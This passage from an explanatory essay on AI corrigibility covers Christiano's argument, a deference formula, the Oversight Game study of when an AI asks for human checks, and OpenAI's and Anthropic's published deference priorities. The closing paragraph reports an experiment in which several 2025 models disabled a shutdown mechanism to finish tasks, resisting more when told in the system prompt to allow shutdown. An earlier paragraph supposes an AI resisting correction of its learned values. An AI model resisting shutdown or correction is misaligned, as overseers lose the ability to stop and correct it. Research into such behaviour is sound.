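The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes a different approach in the essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He argues that people generally want to know what their AI is doing, keep control of it and correct its mistakes, so an AI that acts as its user would want should help them do all three. He also expects that an AI that is only roughly corrigible would still help people find and repair its remaining faults, so designers wouldn't have to get everything right at first.

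In the mail example, this amounts to adding a term h for how much the user values making the decision herself:

Δ = 10 · (min(b, 1 − b) − ε) − c + h

Suppose h is 1.5, she errs 10% of the time, and asking her carries no penalty. Even if the assistant is certain of her wishes about the mail, Δ is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The assistant now keeps deferring even when it fully knows θ, because θ includes her wish for deference. Nobody is worse off either, since she gets something she values from each question.

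The AI keeps deferring only if h is large enough to offset her errors. If archiving were worth +100 or −100, those errors would lose 10 per decision, far more than an h of 1.5 would offset, so the AI would bypass her in the most important cases. People may well care more about control when more is at stake, but that helps only if the AI has learned it.

This makes the remedy vulnerable to the problem it is meant to solve. The AI learns h from human behaviour, as it does the rest of θ, so it can settle on an estimate that is too low and would then have a reason to resist anyone who tried to correct that estimate. Christiano's argument works if the first version already values correction enough to accept it, but we can't tell from the formula how likely that is.

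### A rule for when to ask

A designer may also want a rule that saves human attention without requiring a model of what the human wants. In *The Oversight Game*, an existing AI proposes an action at each step and chooses whether to go ahead or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or check. She can change the action only if the AI asks and she checks. Both players lose points for unsafe actions, questions and checks, so the designer needs a list of unsafe actions but not θ.

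The paper proves that if both players share this reward, some safe pair of policies uses the least possible oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. In the first experiment, the researchers put lava on the route an AI had learned to take across a grid. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for a question and a check. Leaving aside delays, asking is worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe step is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. This threshold doesn't change as the AI learns about the human's wishes. After training, the pair avoided the lava entirely and used oversight in about 28% of steps, although the "human" could only substitute a random safe move.

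In a second experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned the roles of AI and human on office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On tasks held out from training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. No real people took part. The designer also has to know which actions are unsafe, and the human has no way to intervene if the AI doesn't ask.

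### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, aims for models that empower developers and users without causing serious harm. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which it doesn't want models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company's reason is respect for human autonomy. It argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. Because this deference rests on a stated priority, it doesn't require the model to be uncertain about anything.

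A developer could also combine uncertainty about what people want with a stated priority on human oversight. The model would treat instructions as evidence about θ, as in an assistance game, but it would stay under human oversight however small its uncertainty became.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines a priority with a different kind of uncertainty, about whether the model's own values are good. Anthropic asks Claude to generally put safety, meaning not undermining human oversight of AI, ahead of its other values, including its ethics. Training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. Anthropic therefore wants the priority to hold even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Claude may still object or refuse to take part in something, but it shouldn't resist correction through deception or sabotage.

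The relevant doubt is the developers' doubt about the model, which doesn't shrink when the model learns more about its users. The cautious designer in the earlier mail example had the same kind of doubt. To reduce that doubt, people need evidence about the model's values that they can check for themselves.

A model also doesn't necessarily act on the priorities it is given in writing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were told partway through a series of tasks that they were about to be shut down. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. When the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over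 what users write, most of the models became more likely to resist shutdown.
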